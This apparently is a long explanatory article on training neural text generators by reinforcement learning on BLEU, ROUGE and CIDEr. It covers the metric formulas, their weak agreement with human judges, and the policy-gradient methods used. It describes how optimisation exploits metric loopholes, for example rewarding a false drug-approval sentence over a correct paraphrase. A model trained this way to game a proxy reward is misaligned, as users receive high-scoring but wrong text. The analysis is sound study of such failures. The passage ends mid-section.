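# Training text generators on BLEU-style metrics with reinforcement learning, and why n-gram rewards miss meaning

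## Why would anyone train a text generator on its evaluation score?

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", is a score for judging machine translation. A program compares the machine's output with a reference text, usually written by a person, and counts the short runs of words (n-grams) that the two share. More overlap gives a higher score. Similar scores exist for summaries, image captions and corrected grammar. All of these scores were originally used only for evaluation, but from 2015 researchers also trained neural text generators to maximize them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out outputs and a numerical reward makes the better-scoring ones more probable.

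Training a text generator on its evaluation score is, in a sense, teaching to the test. Researchers did it because of how these models ordinarily learn.

### One word at a time

A sequence model starts from an input, such as a French sentence, a news article or a photograph. It assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the first word of the output, and a decoding procedure picks one. The model then uses the input and that word to compute probabilities for the second word, and continues in this way until it produces a marker that ends the text. For translation, RBC Borealis' *Tutorial #7* describes the usual design, in which an encoder turns the source sentence into a set of numbers and a decoder generates the translation from them step by step. In 2015 the decoder was normally a recurrent network, which carries a running summary of the words so far. Present-day chatbots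 use a different architecture, the transformer, but most still produce text piece by piece in this way.

Each word's probability depends on the words before it, so multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. *Neural Language Generation* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2020) treats translation and summarisation as two cases of this scheme, in which the probabilities also depend on the source sentence or the document to be summarised. The simplest decoding procedure, greedy search, takes the most probable word at every step. It can miss the most probable sentence, because a less probable word now may lead to a more probable sentence overall. Beam search therefore extends several partial sentences at once, which takes several times as much computation.

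Text generators standardly learn their word probabilities through maximum-likelihood training. RBC Borealis uses the example of a reference translation that reads "Birds are resting on branches". The training procedure gives the model the source sentence and checks how much probability it assigns to "Birds" as the first word. Then it supplies "Birds" and checks the probability of "are", supplies "Birds are" and checks "resting", and continues to the end of the sentence. It adjusts the model's weights to raise all these probabilities slightly, then moves to the next sentence pair. At every step, the preceding words come from the reference, even if the model would have generated different ones.

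Training a generator to predict the next word of reference texts has several advantages. Every word of every reference provides a correction, and ordinary calculus gives the direction to adjust each weight. The model doesn't have to write anything during training, which saves time. Large language models still learn this way before any reinforcement learning begins.

### What BLEU was for

Researchers used to rely on people to judge whether a translation system had improved. Banerjee and Lavie (2005) note in *METEOR* that human evaluation is slow and expensive and requires trained bilingual judges. In 2002, researchers at IBM offered BLEU as a cheap substitute. It compares a system's outputs on a test set with reference translations and gives the whole system one score, and a research group can run it again after every change to the program. Groups in TIDES, a translation programme of the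 US defence research agency DARPA, used BLEU to compare their systems with one another.

BLEU was meant to score a whole system over a whole test set. Overlap with a reference is a weak measure of any one sentence's quality, since a good translation may use other words, but some of that luck averages out over hundreds of sentences. On a Chinese-to-English test set of 920 sentences, Banerjee and Lavie found a correlation of 0.817 between the BLEU scores of translation systems and the average ratings that human judges gave them, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The figure is rough because there were only seven systems, but it shows why people were content to use BLEU for ranking. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) describes BLEU's agreement with human judgement as high over a corpus but poor for single sentences. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which normally assigns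 rewards one sentence at a time.

Similar metrics soon followed BLEU. They also match an output against references, and differ mostly in the task and in what counts as a match.

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) presented four measures for scoring summaries. They count the n-grams, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with a reference, emphasising how much of the reference the summary covers. Three of the measures were used that year in a large evaluation of summarisers sponsored by NIST, the US standards institute.

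METEOR, another translation metric, matches a word in the output to a word in the reference if the two are identical, share a stem or are synonyms. It lowers the score when the matched words are scattered.

CIDEr scores an image caption by comparing it with many human descriptions of the same picture, giving less weight to phrases that are common across pictures.

The name GLEU refers to two different scores. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) uses it for a variant of BLEU, intended as a reward, that behaves better on single sentences. *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses it for a score for corrected sentences that also takes into account the n-grams of the uncorrected original.

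### Two complaints about likelihood training

By 2015, researchers usually trained a text generator by maximum likelihood and tested it with BLEU, ROUGE or a similar metric. Two quite different complaints about this practice, often made together, led researchers to train on the metric itself.

One reason is exposure bias, the name that Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave to a gap between training and use. During training, the model continues reference sentences written by people, but in use it has to continue its own output. Suppose it has produced "The birds are put" instead of "Birds are resting on branches". The reference sentences rarely went wrong in this way, so the model has had little practice at recovering. Its next word may well be poor too, which makes the one after that harder still, and errors pile up along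 the sentence.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) had already proposed a remedy that did not involve metrics. Training starts with the reference's words as input and gradually replaces more of them with words the model has produced, so the model learns to continue from its own output. Bengio and colleagues reported gains on several tasks and used the method in their winning entry to a 2015 captioning contest.

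Ranzato and colleagues objected that scheduled sampling changes the model's input but not its target. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". Word-by-word correction makes sense only while the output and the reference are aligned. After they diverge, it makes more sense to score the finished sentence as a whole, and BLEU was an existing way to do that.

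The other complaint is that the loss (the quantity that training reduces) doesn't match the score used to evaluate the model. Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Monday", and a model that has generated "The committee" gives "postponed" a probability of 41% and "delayed" 39%. Greedy search picks "postponed". If the two probabilities were swapped, the loss would hardly change, but the output would contain "delayed", and three of the sentence's four 4-grams would no longer match even if the rest stayed the same. If training instead raises "postponed" from 50% to 90%, the loss falls a good deal, but the output and its BLEU score don't change. Training can therefore go into changes that don't affect the score. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* describes this mismatch with BLEU as the main problem with the likelihood objective.

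The mismatch between the training loss and BLEU is a defect only to the extent that BLEU measures the right thing. Exposure bias would be a defect under any standard of quality, because a model that can't recover from its own mistakes produces bad text. In the committee example, the lower BLEU score is wrong, because "delayed" is a perfectly good word there. A researcher who closes the gap between loss and metric has improved the model's score but not necessarily its translations.

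Reinforcement learning offered a way to address both problems. The model trains on complete outputs that it generates itself, which addresses exposure bias, and the reward is the test metric, which addresses the mismatch between training and evaluation. BLEU changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Policy gradient methods avoid this obstacle because they need only the score of each sampled output.

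### Tuning on BLEU before neural networks

By 2015, statistical translation systems, the dominant kind before neural ones, had been doing something like training on BLEU for over a decade. The overview page *Parameter Tuning* explains that such a system consists of several models, each weighted according to its importance. One model might estimate how likely one phrase is to be a translation of another, and a second might estimate how natural the resulting English sounds. Someone has to choose how much weight to give each model.

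*Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) proposed the method that became standard. For each sentence in a tuning set, the system lists its best candidate translations. The weights determine which candidate ranks highest, and the metric scores the top-ranked candidates. A small change in a weight usually leaves these candidates the same, so the metric stays constant until a different candidate ranks highest, and then it jumps. Och's procedure therefore varies the weights along one line at a time, finds the points where the top-ranked candidate changes, evaluates the metric there and keeps the best setting. It then repeats the search along another line.

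Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, remark that evaluation metrics had in this way become training targets. They tested Och's hope for his method, that "improved evaluation measures lead directly to improved machine translation quality". They tuned Chinese-to-English and Arabic-to-English systems on a range of metrics and paid online workers to compare the translations. One metric was TERp, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, allowing for synonyms and paraphrases. Although earlier studies had found that TERp agreed with human judgement better than BLEU did, tuning on it did not give better translations. People preferred the BLEU-tuned system's output in 57.5% of the Chinese-to-English comparisons, and there was no real difference for Arabic-to-English.

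BLEU and its close relative NIST were the best general choices for tuning, so people who chose BLEU in 2015 had a decent track record to point to. But its success evidently didn't come from tracking human opinion most closely, since TERp did that better and made a worse target. Agreement with human judges is a separate property from fitness as a training target, and in 2010 nobody had a good account of what made a metric a good target.

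The systems in this experiment had only 14 and 16 weights to tune, so tuning could change how much they relied on each component but couldn't give them a new way of writing. Cer and colleagues found that tuning on an edit-based metric that allows words to change places gave much the same results as tuning on one that doesn't, apparently because the systems were too rigid to use the extra freedom. A neural network has millions of weights and can put any word after any other. BLEU may have worked well as a target for the old systems partly because they were so rigid, in which case its success with them is weak evidence that it will work for neural networks.

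### From ranking to maximising

All of this assumes that a score that ranks systems reasonably well is also safe to maximise, though researchers seldom defended this separately.

If better translations tend to share more n-grams with the reference, it is reasonable to expect that training a model to increase this overlap will generally improve its translations. Researchers also have an incentive to use a method that raises BLEU directly when their field reports its progress in BLEU.

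But the correlation comes from the output of systems built to translate, where overlap and quality rise together because competent translation produces both. Maximising the score can produce texts that no ordinary system would have written and no judge has rated, and the correlation is not evidence of their quality. Cer and colleagues listed this first among the possible dangers of training on a metric. As an example, they suggested that without BLEU's penalty for outputs that are too short, tuning would probably yield systems that strongly favour absurdly short translations, since a few safe words can match the reference perfectly.

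Vedantam and colleagues had a similar worry about their own metric, CIDEr, and addressed it before anyone had trained a captioning model on it by reinforcement learning. They saw that a caption could sometimes score higher by running long and repeating the words most likely to match. So they published a more robust version, CIDEr-D, which penalises differences in length from the references, gives no credit for repeating a phrase more often than a reference does, and requires the correct form of each word. These are sensible repairs, but they block only tricks the designers anticipated, and an optimiser can exploit others.

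## How does BLEU score a sentence, and what does exact matching miss?

The weaknesses that an optimiser can exploit in BLEU follow from its formula, which is short enough to work through by hand.

### The formula

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It computes precision separately for 1-grams (single words), 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams, which gives four fractions, p1 to p4. For an eight-word output, the denominators are 8, 7, 6 and 5, the number of n-grams of each length.

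BLEU counts an n-gram as matched at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this rule, called clipping, an output could raise its precision by repeating words from the reference. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013), in *BLEU Deconstructed*, repeat an example from the original BLEU paper, in which the reference is "there is a cat on the blue mat" and the output is "there there there is is is a cat". All eight output words occur in the reference, so p1 would be 8/8 without clipping. With clipping, only one "there" and one "is" count, along with "a" and "cat", so p1 is 4/8.

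Precision also favours short outputs. The output "there is" matches the cat sentence perfectly but leaves out the rest of it. Recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, would be low here. But BLEU's designers wanted it to work with several references, and no good translation contains the words of all of them, so they used a brevity penalty instead. If the output has c words and the reference has r, the penalty BP equals 1 when c is larger than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. An output half as long as the reference keeps 37% of its score.

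The complete formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The fourth root of the product of the four precisions is their geometric mean. Unlike an ordinary average, it is zero whenever any precision is zero.

With several references, an n-gram counts if it occurs in any of them, its count is clipped to the most times it occurs in any one reference, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the output. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) note in *Tangled up in BLEU* that, in practice, researchers in recent years had used BLEU with a single reference.

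To score a whole test set, the program adds up the matches and the n-grams over all sentences before dividing, and it compares total lengths. One sentence without a matching 4-gram therefore doesn't make the whole score zero. But pooling the lengths creates a loophole, which Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016), in *Climbing Mount BLEU*, report from earlier work. A system that translates several genres can raise its score by writing long sentences in the genre it handles well and short ones in the harder genres. The brevity penalty doesn't change because the total length stays the same.

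### The cost of a missing "not"

Suppose the reference is "the drug was not approved for children under twelve", and a system produces "the drug was approved for children under twelve". All eight words of the output occur in the reference, so p1 is 8/8. Of its seven 2-grams, only "was approved" is absent from the reference, so p2 is 6/7. Two of the six 3-grams and three of the five 4-grams span the missing "not", so p3 is 4/6 and p4 is 2/5. The geometric mean of the four is 0.69. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 9/8), or 0.88, and BLEU is 0.61.

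That score is very high for a sentence that states the opposite of the reference. It is 61 on a scale of 0 to 100, whereas the standard statistical system that Smith and colleagues ran on 52 German news documents averaged 19.3.

A correct paraphrase can score far lower. "Regulators refused to license the medicine for under-twelves" shares only the words "the" and "for" with the reference. It has no matching 2-gram, so its BLEU score is zero.

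Single sentences often get a BLEU score of zero because many decent translations share no 4-gram with their one reference. The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small number to the top and bottom of each fraction. A common version adds 1 to both for every n above 1, so 0/7 becomes 1/8. The table compares four outputs with and without this smoothing, ignoring capitals and counting "under-twelves" as one word.

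| Output | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | BP | BLEU | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the drug was approved for children under twelve | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| the drug was not authorised for children under twelve | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| the medicine was not authorised for children under twelve | 7/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| regulators refused to license the medicine for under-twelves | 2/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.15 |

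Smoothing removes the zero, but the false sentence still scores more than four times as high as the correct paraphrase. The size of the gap is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the number added, and Song and colleagues point out that nobody knows what number would be reasonable. Adding 0.1 instead of 1 cuts the paraphrase's score from 0.15 to 0.03.

Smoothing doesn't separate the paraphrase from nonsense either. "Seven purple giraffes ate the piano for breakfast" also has eight words, of which "the" and "for" match the reference, so it gets the same score as the paraphrase with any kind of smoothing.

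### What the matches leave out

Exact matching gives no credit for synonyms. As with "delayed" in the committee example, changing "approved" to "authorised" preserves the meaning, yet in the table it lowers the score slightly more than losing "not" does. A second synonym, "medicine" for "drug", lowers the score to 0.37, although the meaning is still intact.

The same thing happens with real translations. In *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn compared two outputs from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems. In one reference translation, an Iranian official "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. One output used "will not attend" and "interfering" instead. Two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy, which is how much of the reference's content it conveyed. The other output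 was so muddled that a reader could not tell the official was staying away, and the judges gave it 3 and 2. But the two outputs matched similar numbers of n-grams. The good one matched 24 single words and twelve 4-grams, and the muddled one matched 27 single words and ten 4-grams.

BLEU gives "not" no more weight than any other word. Since the formula has no recall term, leaving a word out lowers the score only by making the sentence slightly shorter and breaking the few n-grams that spanned the gap. Some researchers have proposed giving rarer words more weight, much as CIDEr does with phrases in captions. This would help with names and technical terms, but not with the drug sentence, because "not" is one of the most common words in English.

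Word order affects a BLEU score only within runs of up to four words. In the false drug sentence, "was approved" is the only pair of neighbouring words that does not appear in the reference. Splitting the sentence between those two words and swapping the parts gives "approved for children under twelve the drug was", which has the same score of 0.61.

Callison-Burch and colleagues counted the ways an output can be reordered without lowering its BLEU score. An output of k words with b matching 2-grams splits into k − b blocks, which can go in any order without losing a match. That gives (k − b)! arrangements that score at least as well as the original. One of their examples is "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." It has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and ten matching 2-grams. Its eight blocks have 8!, or 40,320, arrangements, including one that begins "which will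 he was, when taken". Words that match nothing can also be replaced with any other words that match nothing. They note that "black" and "helicopters" would score as well as "when" and "taken".

Better translations have fewer breaks, so they can be rearranged in fewer ways. Even so, in the 2005 evaluation, some sentences from the system with the second-best BLEU score had more than 10^73 possible arrangements.

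Real systems seldom shuffle blocks of words at random, but BLEU can still score a scrambled sentence above one in the right order. Boyd-Graber's lecture slides, *Applications*, use the reference "Israeli officials are responsible for airport security". The output "airport security Israeli officials are responsible" scores 52%. "Israeli officials responsibility of airport safety" is poor English but keeps the right order, and it scores zero because it has no matching 3-gram.

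This matters more because a sentence can have more than one proper translation. Boyd-Graber's slides list ten English translations, from a 2001 evaluation set, of the Chinese sentence behind that example. Another is "Israel presides over the security of the airport". It shares two words and no 2-gram with the version about Israeli officials, so each would score zero if the other were the reference.

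More references help. If the drug example had a second reference, "regulators refused to license the drug for under-twelves", the score of the correct paraphrase would rise from 0 to 0.59. But the number of valid wordings grows very quickly with sentence length, and a handful of references covers few of them. Extra references also create new ways for nonsense to score, because BLEU accepts n-grams from different references in the same output. Callison-Burch and colleagues used four references to assemble a string that begins "was being led to the calm as he was would take" and scores the same as the original output about the American plane.

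### How well BLEU agrees with human judges

Song and colleagues measured agreement on single sentences using 10,278 pairs from evaluations held between 2009 and 2011, keeping those on which the human judges mostly agreed. Their measure was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that the metric and the judges order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. Smoothed BLEU reached 0.21, which means it matched the judges' choice about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The longer n-grams made BLEU worse at judging single sentences. A much simpler score, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output, reached 0.27, or about 64%.

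BLEU agreed with human judgments much better for whole systems. On 2008 data for six translation directions, its ranking of the systems had an average correlation of 0.80 with the human ranking.

Reiter found the same split in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), which collected 284 correlations from 34 papers. He based his thresholds on medical standards for indirect measures of health, calling correlations of at least 0.85 high and those from 0.70 to 0.85 medium. Most results for whole translation systems were medium or high, but those for individual texts and for systems that generate text for other purposes were poor. This is a reason to be cautious about using BLEU as a reward for tasks other than translation.

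Reiter also found that the correlations for whole systems vary widely. WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, compares metrics with human rankings, and BLEU's correlation for English-to-German news was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. The language pair and the kind of text were the same each year, so the correlation evidently depends on which systems enter and how people judge them. Only one of the 34 papers checked whole-system BLEU scores against what people could do with the text, and its correlations were low or negative.

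Some of BLEU's highest correlations with human ratings depend heavily on a few bad systems. Mathur and colleagues examined the 2019 WMT results, where BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 for English to German. Two of the 22 systems were much worse than the rest, and any reasonable metric would put them at the bottom. Without them, the correlation was 0.81. Removing outliers also lowered the correlation for English to Kazakh from 0.85 to 0.58, but raised it for Gujarati to English, because most metrics had scored the outlier there too highly.

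BLEU is least reliable for the comparison researchers usually want to make, between a new system and a slightly older one. Mathur and colleagues found that when BLEU rose by one or two points out of 100, the size of gain papers typically report, human judges saw a real improvement only about half the time. Even when two systems were three to five points apart, judges saw no clear difference in about a quarter of the pairs.

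BLEU still compares well with some newer metrics. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested dozens of metrics on 14 language pairs with references. When two systems were compared, BLEU matched the human raters' choice of the better one in about 77% of cases. The language model GPT-4.1, used as a judge without a reference, matched it in 85%, but COMET-22, a learned metric (a neural network trained to predict human ratings), did so in only 70%. Lavie and colleagues found the strength of the older metrics surprising and could not fully explain it. They had chosen longer and harder texts than usual and more languages, which may have put learned metrics at a disadvantage.

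On single passages, BLEU matched the raters' judgment of which of two translations was better, or whether they were tied, 54% of the time. The best metric got 56%, and a control metric that scored translations without the source or the reference got 49%. So BLEU gained little from comparing translations with the reference, although no other metric did much better.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* found BLEU close to random for translations from Spanish into Esperanto and moderately good in the other direction. Learned metrics did clearly better in both. *Hy-MT3*, a paper on multilingual translation models, quotes the 2026 WMT figures for chrF, a relative of BLEU that counts runs of characters instead of words. chrF scored 0.890 for whole systems and 0.601 for single segments, on measures where 1 is perfect agreement.

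### Why averaging rescues BLEU, and when it stops working

BLEU's defenders have a good explanation for how a metric can rank systems well even when it is nearly useless for any one sentence. Suppose system A is better than system B, but BLEU gives A's version the higher score on only 60% of sentences. If BLEU's mistakes are independent, the probability that A scores higher on most of a 500-sentence test set is well above 99.9%. Both systems are also scored against the same references, so an oddly worded reference tends to lower both scores.

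Even BLEU's critics consider it useful for some purposes. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought it suitable for tracking changes to a single system, for comparing systems of similar design, and for tuning the few weights in a statistical system until a better metric was available. Reiter concluded that it was fine for its original purpose of letting developers reject bad ideas quickly.

Averaging BLEU over many sentences cancels out its errors only if they do not consistently favour some systems over others. In the 2005 Arabic-to-English evaluation, the entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six were statistical systems of similar design, most of them tuned on BLEU. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy ratings, but with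 the edited entry included it accounted for only 14%. Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU also greatly underestimated the quality of Systran, a translation system built on hand-written rules. A larger test set would not have helped, because BLEU would have had the same bias on the new sentences.

A model that searches for high-scoring sentences produces a bias of this kind by itself. Ordinary systems choose their words without knowing the reference, so BLEU's mistakes sometimes raise their scores and sometimes lower them. A search keeps whatever scores best, so it favours outputs that BLEU overrates. Given the four sentences in the table, it would pick the one telling parents the drug is approved, because that sentence has the highest unsmoothed score. Repeating the search on a thousand other sentences would not cancel out such mistakes, because they all push the score upwards.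 Smith and colleagues found nonsense with high BLEU scores when they searched for it directly.

The 2025 results show a milder form of this in working translation systems. Some developers now tune their systems on learned metrics such as COMET. When Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that may have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769. Few developers still tune on BLEU, so these figures are poor evidence of how well it would agree with raters if they did.

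## How can a model be trained on a score that has no gradient?

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. This doesn't work for BLEU, because the score changes only when the output's words change. In the committee example, the score stays the same until "delayed" becomes more probable than "postponed", then drops suddenly. The gradient of BLEU is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it can't show how to adjust the weights.

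Och's method for statistical systems could search from one jump in the score to the next because those systems had only a handful of weights, but training a network with millions of weights requires a gradient.

Reinforcement learning gets a gradient by maximising the expected reward, which is the average score of all the outputs the model could produce, weighted by their probabilities. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of a sentence with only three possible translations, which score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the expected score is 0.50. Moving the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises the expected score smoothly to 0.83.

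### The policy gradient

Let p(y) be the probability of an output y, r(y) its reward, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The expected reward J is the sum of p(y) r(y) over all possible outputs. Its gradient is:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y)

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y)

The first line holds because r(y) is a fixed number for each sentence, so only the probabilities depend on the weights. The second line follows from ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y).

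This sum is too large to compute directly, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 possible ten-word outputs. But the second line is an average over the model's own outputs, so the program can estimate it by sampling one output and computing r(y) ∇log p(y). The estimate is noisy but correct on average. This is REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that Williams published in 1992. The program only has to differentiate the log-probability, which it already does in maximum-likelihood training. Ranzato and colleagues point out that the two updates are similar, except that REINFORCE treats each sampled word as if it were the reference word and scales the step by the reward.

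BLEU is never negative, so plain REINFORCE makes every sampled output with a non-zero score more probable, including the bad ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward, so that outputs scoring below b become less probable. If b doesn't depend on the sampled output, subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. Its average contribution is Σ p(y) b ∇log p(y) = b ∇Σ p(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A good baseline also makes the individual updates much less noisy.

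Training also works better when the samples vary. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) compared random sampling with beam search for generating training outputs. Random sampling led to BLEU scores 0.2 to 0.3 points higher, probably because beam search produces sentences that are nearly alike.

### MIXER

REINFORCE learns only if some of its samples score well. Ranzato and colleagues could not get it to converge from random weights, because random strings of words almost never match a reference. Their method, MIXER, starts from a model already trained with maximum likelihood and introduces the reward gradually.

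For a 25-word sentence, MIXER might use likelihood training for the first 22 words and REINFORCE for the last three. After several passes through the data, REINFORCE covers the last six words, then the last nine, and finally the whole sentence. At each word, a small extra model predicts the reward from the network's internal state, and this prediction is the baseline.

On German-to-English translation of TED talks, MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 with greedy search. Scheduled sampling, which does not train on a metric, reached 20.12, so most of MIXER's gain may have come from reducing exposure bias. On headline generation, however, MIXER raised ROUGE-2, which counts 2-grams, from 13.01 to 16.22, while scheduled sampling lowered it to 12.18.

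### Self-critical training

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, found a baseline that needs no extra model. For each image, the captioning model produces one caption by random sampling and another by greedy search, and the greedy caption's score is the baseline. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, write the loss in this form:

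L_rl = (r(greedy) − r(sample)) × log p(sample)

If the sample scores higher than the greedy output, the bracket is negative, so lowering the loss makes the sample more probable. If it scores lower, the sample becomes less probable. The model learns only from samples whose scores differ from that of the greedy output, which is what it would currently produce in use.

Rennie and colleagues trained a simple captioning model on CIDEr this way, and its CIDEr score rose from 90.9 to 106.3. MIXER reached 104.9, or 101.9 without a baseline. Luo (2020) later reported in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* that a different baseline was faster and more effective than the greedy caption.

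The drug example shows what happens when the metric is wrong about meaning. The reference is "the drug was not approved for children under twelve". Suppose the greedy output is the correct paraphrase, "regulators refused to license the medicine for under-twelves", with a smoothed BLEU score of 0.15. The sample is the false sentence, "the drug was approved for children under twelve", which scores 0.66. The loss is:

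L_rl = (0.15 − 0.66) × log p(sample) = −0.51 × log p(sample)

Lowering this loss makes the false sentence more probable.

At each position, the network gives every possible word a raw score and converts these scores into probabilities. Ignoring the learning rate, the update raises the sampled word's raw score by 0.51 × (1 − p) and lowers every other word's by 0.51 × p, where p is the probability of the word whose score is changing. If the model sampled "the" as the first word, having given it a probability of 0.3 and "regulators" 0.5, the raw score of "the" would rise by 0.36 and that of "regulators" would fall by 0.26. After "the drug was", the update raises the raw score of "approved" and lowers that of "not".

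Swapping the two outputs doesn't help. If the false sentence were the greedy output and the paraphrase were the sample, the bracket would be +0.51, and training would make the paraphrase less probable. A sample identical to the reference would score 1, higher than both, but training can reinforce it only after the model produces it.

### Comparing several samples at once

A single sample gives a rough estimate, and two later methods draw several for each input.

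Minimum risk training takes its name from the "risk", or expected loss, with negative BLEU as the loss. Shen and colleagues draw up to 100 translations of a sentence, remove duplicates and add the reference. They then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1 within this set:

Q(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

Here y′ runs over the translations in the set, and training maximises the average BLEU score under Q. Because Q sums to 1, one translation can gain weight only if others lose it, which has much the same effect as a baseline. The exponent α keeps the most probable translations from dominating. With the value Shen and colleagues chose, 0.005, a translation a billion times as probable as another gets only about 11% more weight. When they set α to 0.1, BLEU fell dramatically.

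Minimum risk training raised BLEU by up to 7.2 points on Chinese-to-English test sets. The gains were about 1.4 points for English to French and 1.6 for English to German, which had one reference per sentence instead of four. Two people compared 100 Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred the minimum risk system's version in 54 cases and the likelihood-trained system's in 22, and the other preferred them in 53 and 25 cases, respectively.

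*Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* describes minimum risk training as a special case of the policy gradient. But *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) shows that the version with rescaled probabilities maximises something other than expected reward. In its counterexample, a model with one adjustable weight has its highest expected reward at 0.25, but minimum risk training settles near 0.295, where the expected reward is only about 0.002 lower. The proof therefore shows that this version isn't guaranteed to maximise expected reward, but not that it works badly in practice.

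Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics, is now widely used. The model produces a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the program turns each reward r into an "advantage":

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The advantage replaces r − b in the policy gradient. GRPO also limits how much a word's probability can usefully change in one round of updates. The advantage still depends on BLEU, because it compares the BLEU scores of the sentences in a group. If the four drug sentences in the BLEU table formed a group, their smoothed scores would give the false sentence an advantage of about 0.85 and the correct paraphrase about −1.6.

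GRPO's predecessor, PPO, learns its baseline with a second network about as large as the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO saves the memory this network would use but usually needs far more samples per prompt, since it compares each output only with the others for the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt. *BLEUBERI* (2025) applied GRPO with BLEU as the reward to train models to follow instructions.

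*Greedy Search with Probabilistic N-gram Matching for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) avoids sampled rewards. It replaces the count of matching n-grams with a sum of the probabilities that the model gives them, which has a gradient. Training on 2-gram precision in this form raised BLEU by 1.5 points, more than REINFORCE or minimum risk training did in the same experiments.

### One score for a whole sentence

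BLEU gives one score for a complete sentence, and basic REINFORCE applies it to every word. In the self-critical update above, "drug", "approved" and "twelve" all get the same factor of 0.51, because the score doesn't show which words were responsible for it. Training can distinguish good words from bad ones only statistically, over many samples that combine them differently, which is a large part of why the method needs so much sampling.

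Researchers have tried giving each word its own reward or baseline, with little gain. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* spread the reward over the words as the sentence grew, which worked only slightly better than a single reward at the end. Rennie and colleagues tried a separate baseline for each word, computed by keeping the sampled caption up to that word, completing it with greedy search and scoring the result. They found no significant further gain.

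In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) got a clearer effect from a simpler adjustment. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Their standard setting multiplies the reward by 0.95 for every step between a word and the end of the text, so early words get less. Giving all words the full reward raised the sentiment score under PPO from 0.60 to 0.65, but it also raised perplexity from 33.8 to 41.0. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so the increase suggests less natural writing.

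Another option in mathematics is to score each step of a solution, because steps can be right or wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a separate model that does this. BLEU can't judge half a translation this way, since a sentence that starts differently from the reference may still be correct.

### What keeps the output fluent

BLEU does little to enforce grammar, as the shuffled sentences in the previous section showed. Fluency comes mostly from maximum-likelihood training, and researchers have used three methods to preserve it.

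All the main methods start from a likelihood-trained model. Ranzato and colleagues explain the advantage in terms of perplexity, which is roughly the number of candidates for each next word. One of their trained models had a perplexity of 50, against about 10,000 for a random one. Its samples are therefore mostly plausible sentences, and the reward is needed only to pick out the better ones.

Another safeguard is to keep some likelihood training in the loss. Paulus and colleagues use:

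L = γ L_rl + (1 − γ) L_ml

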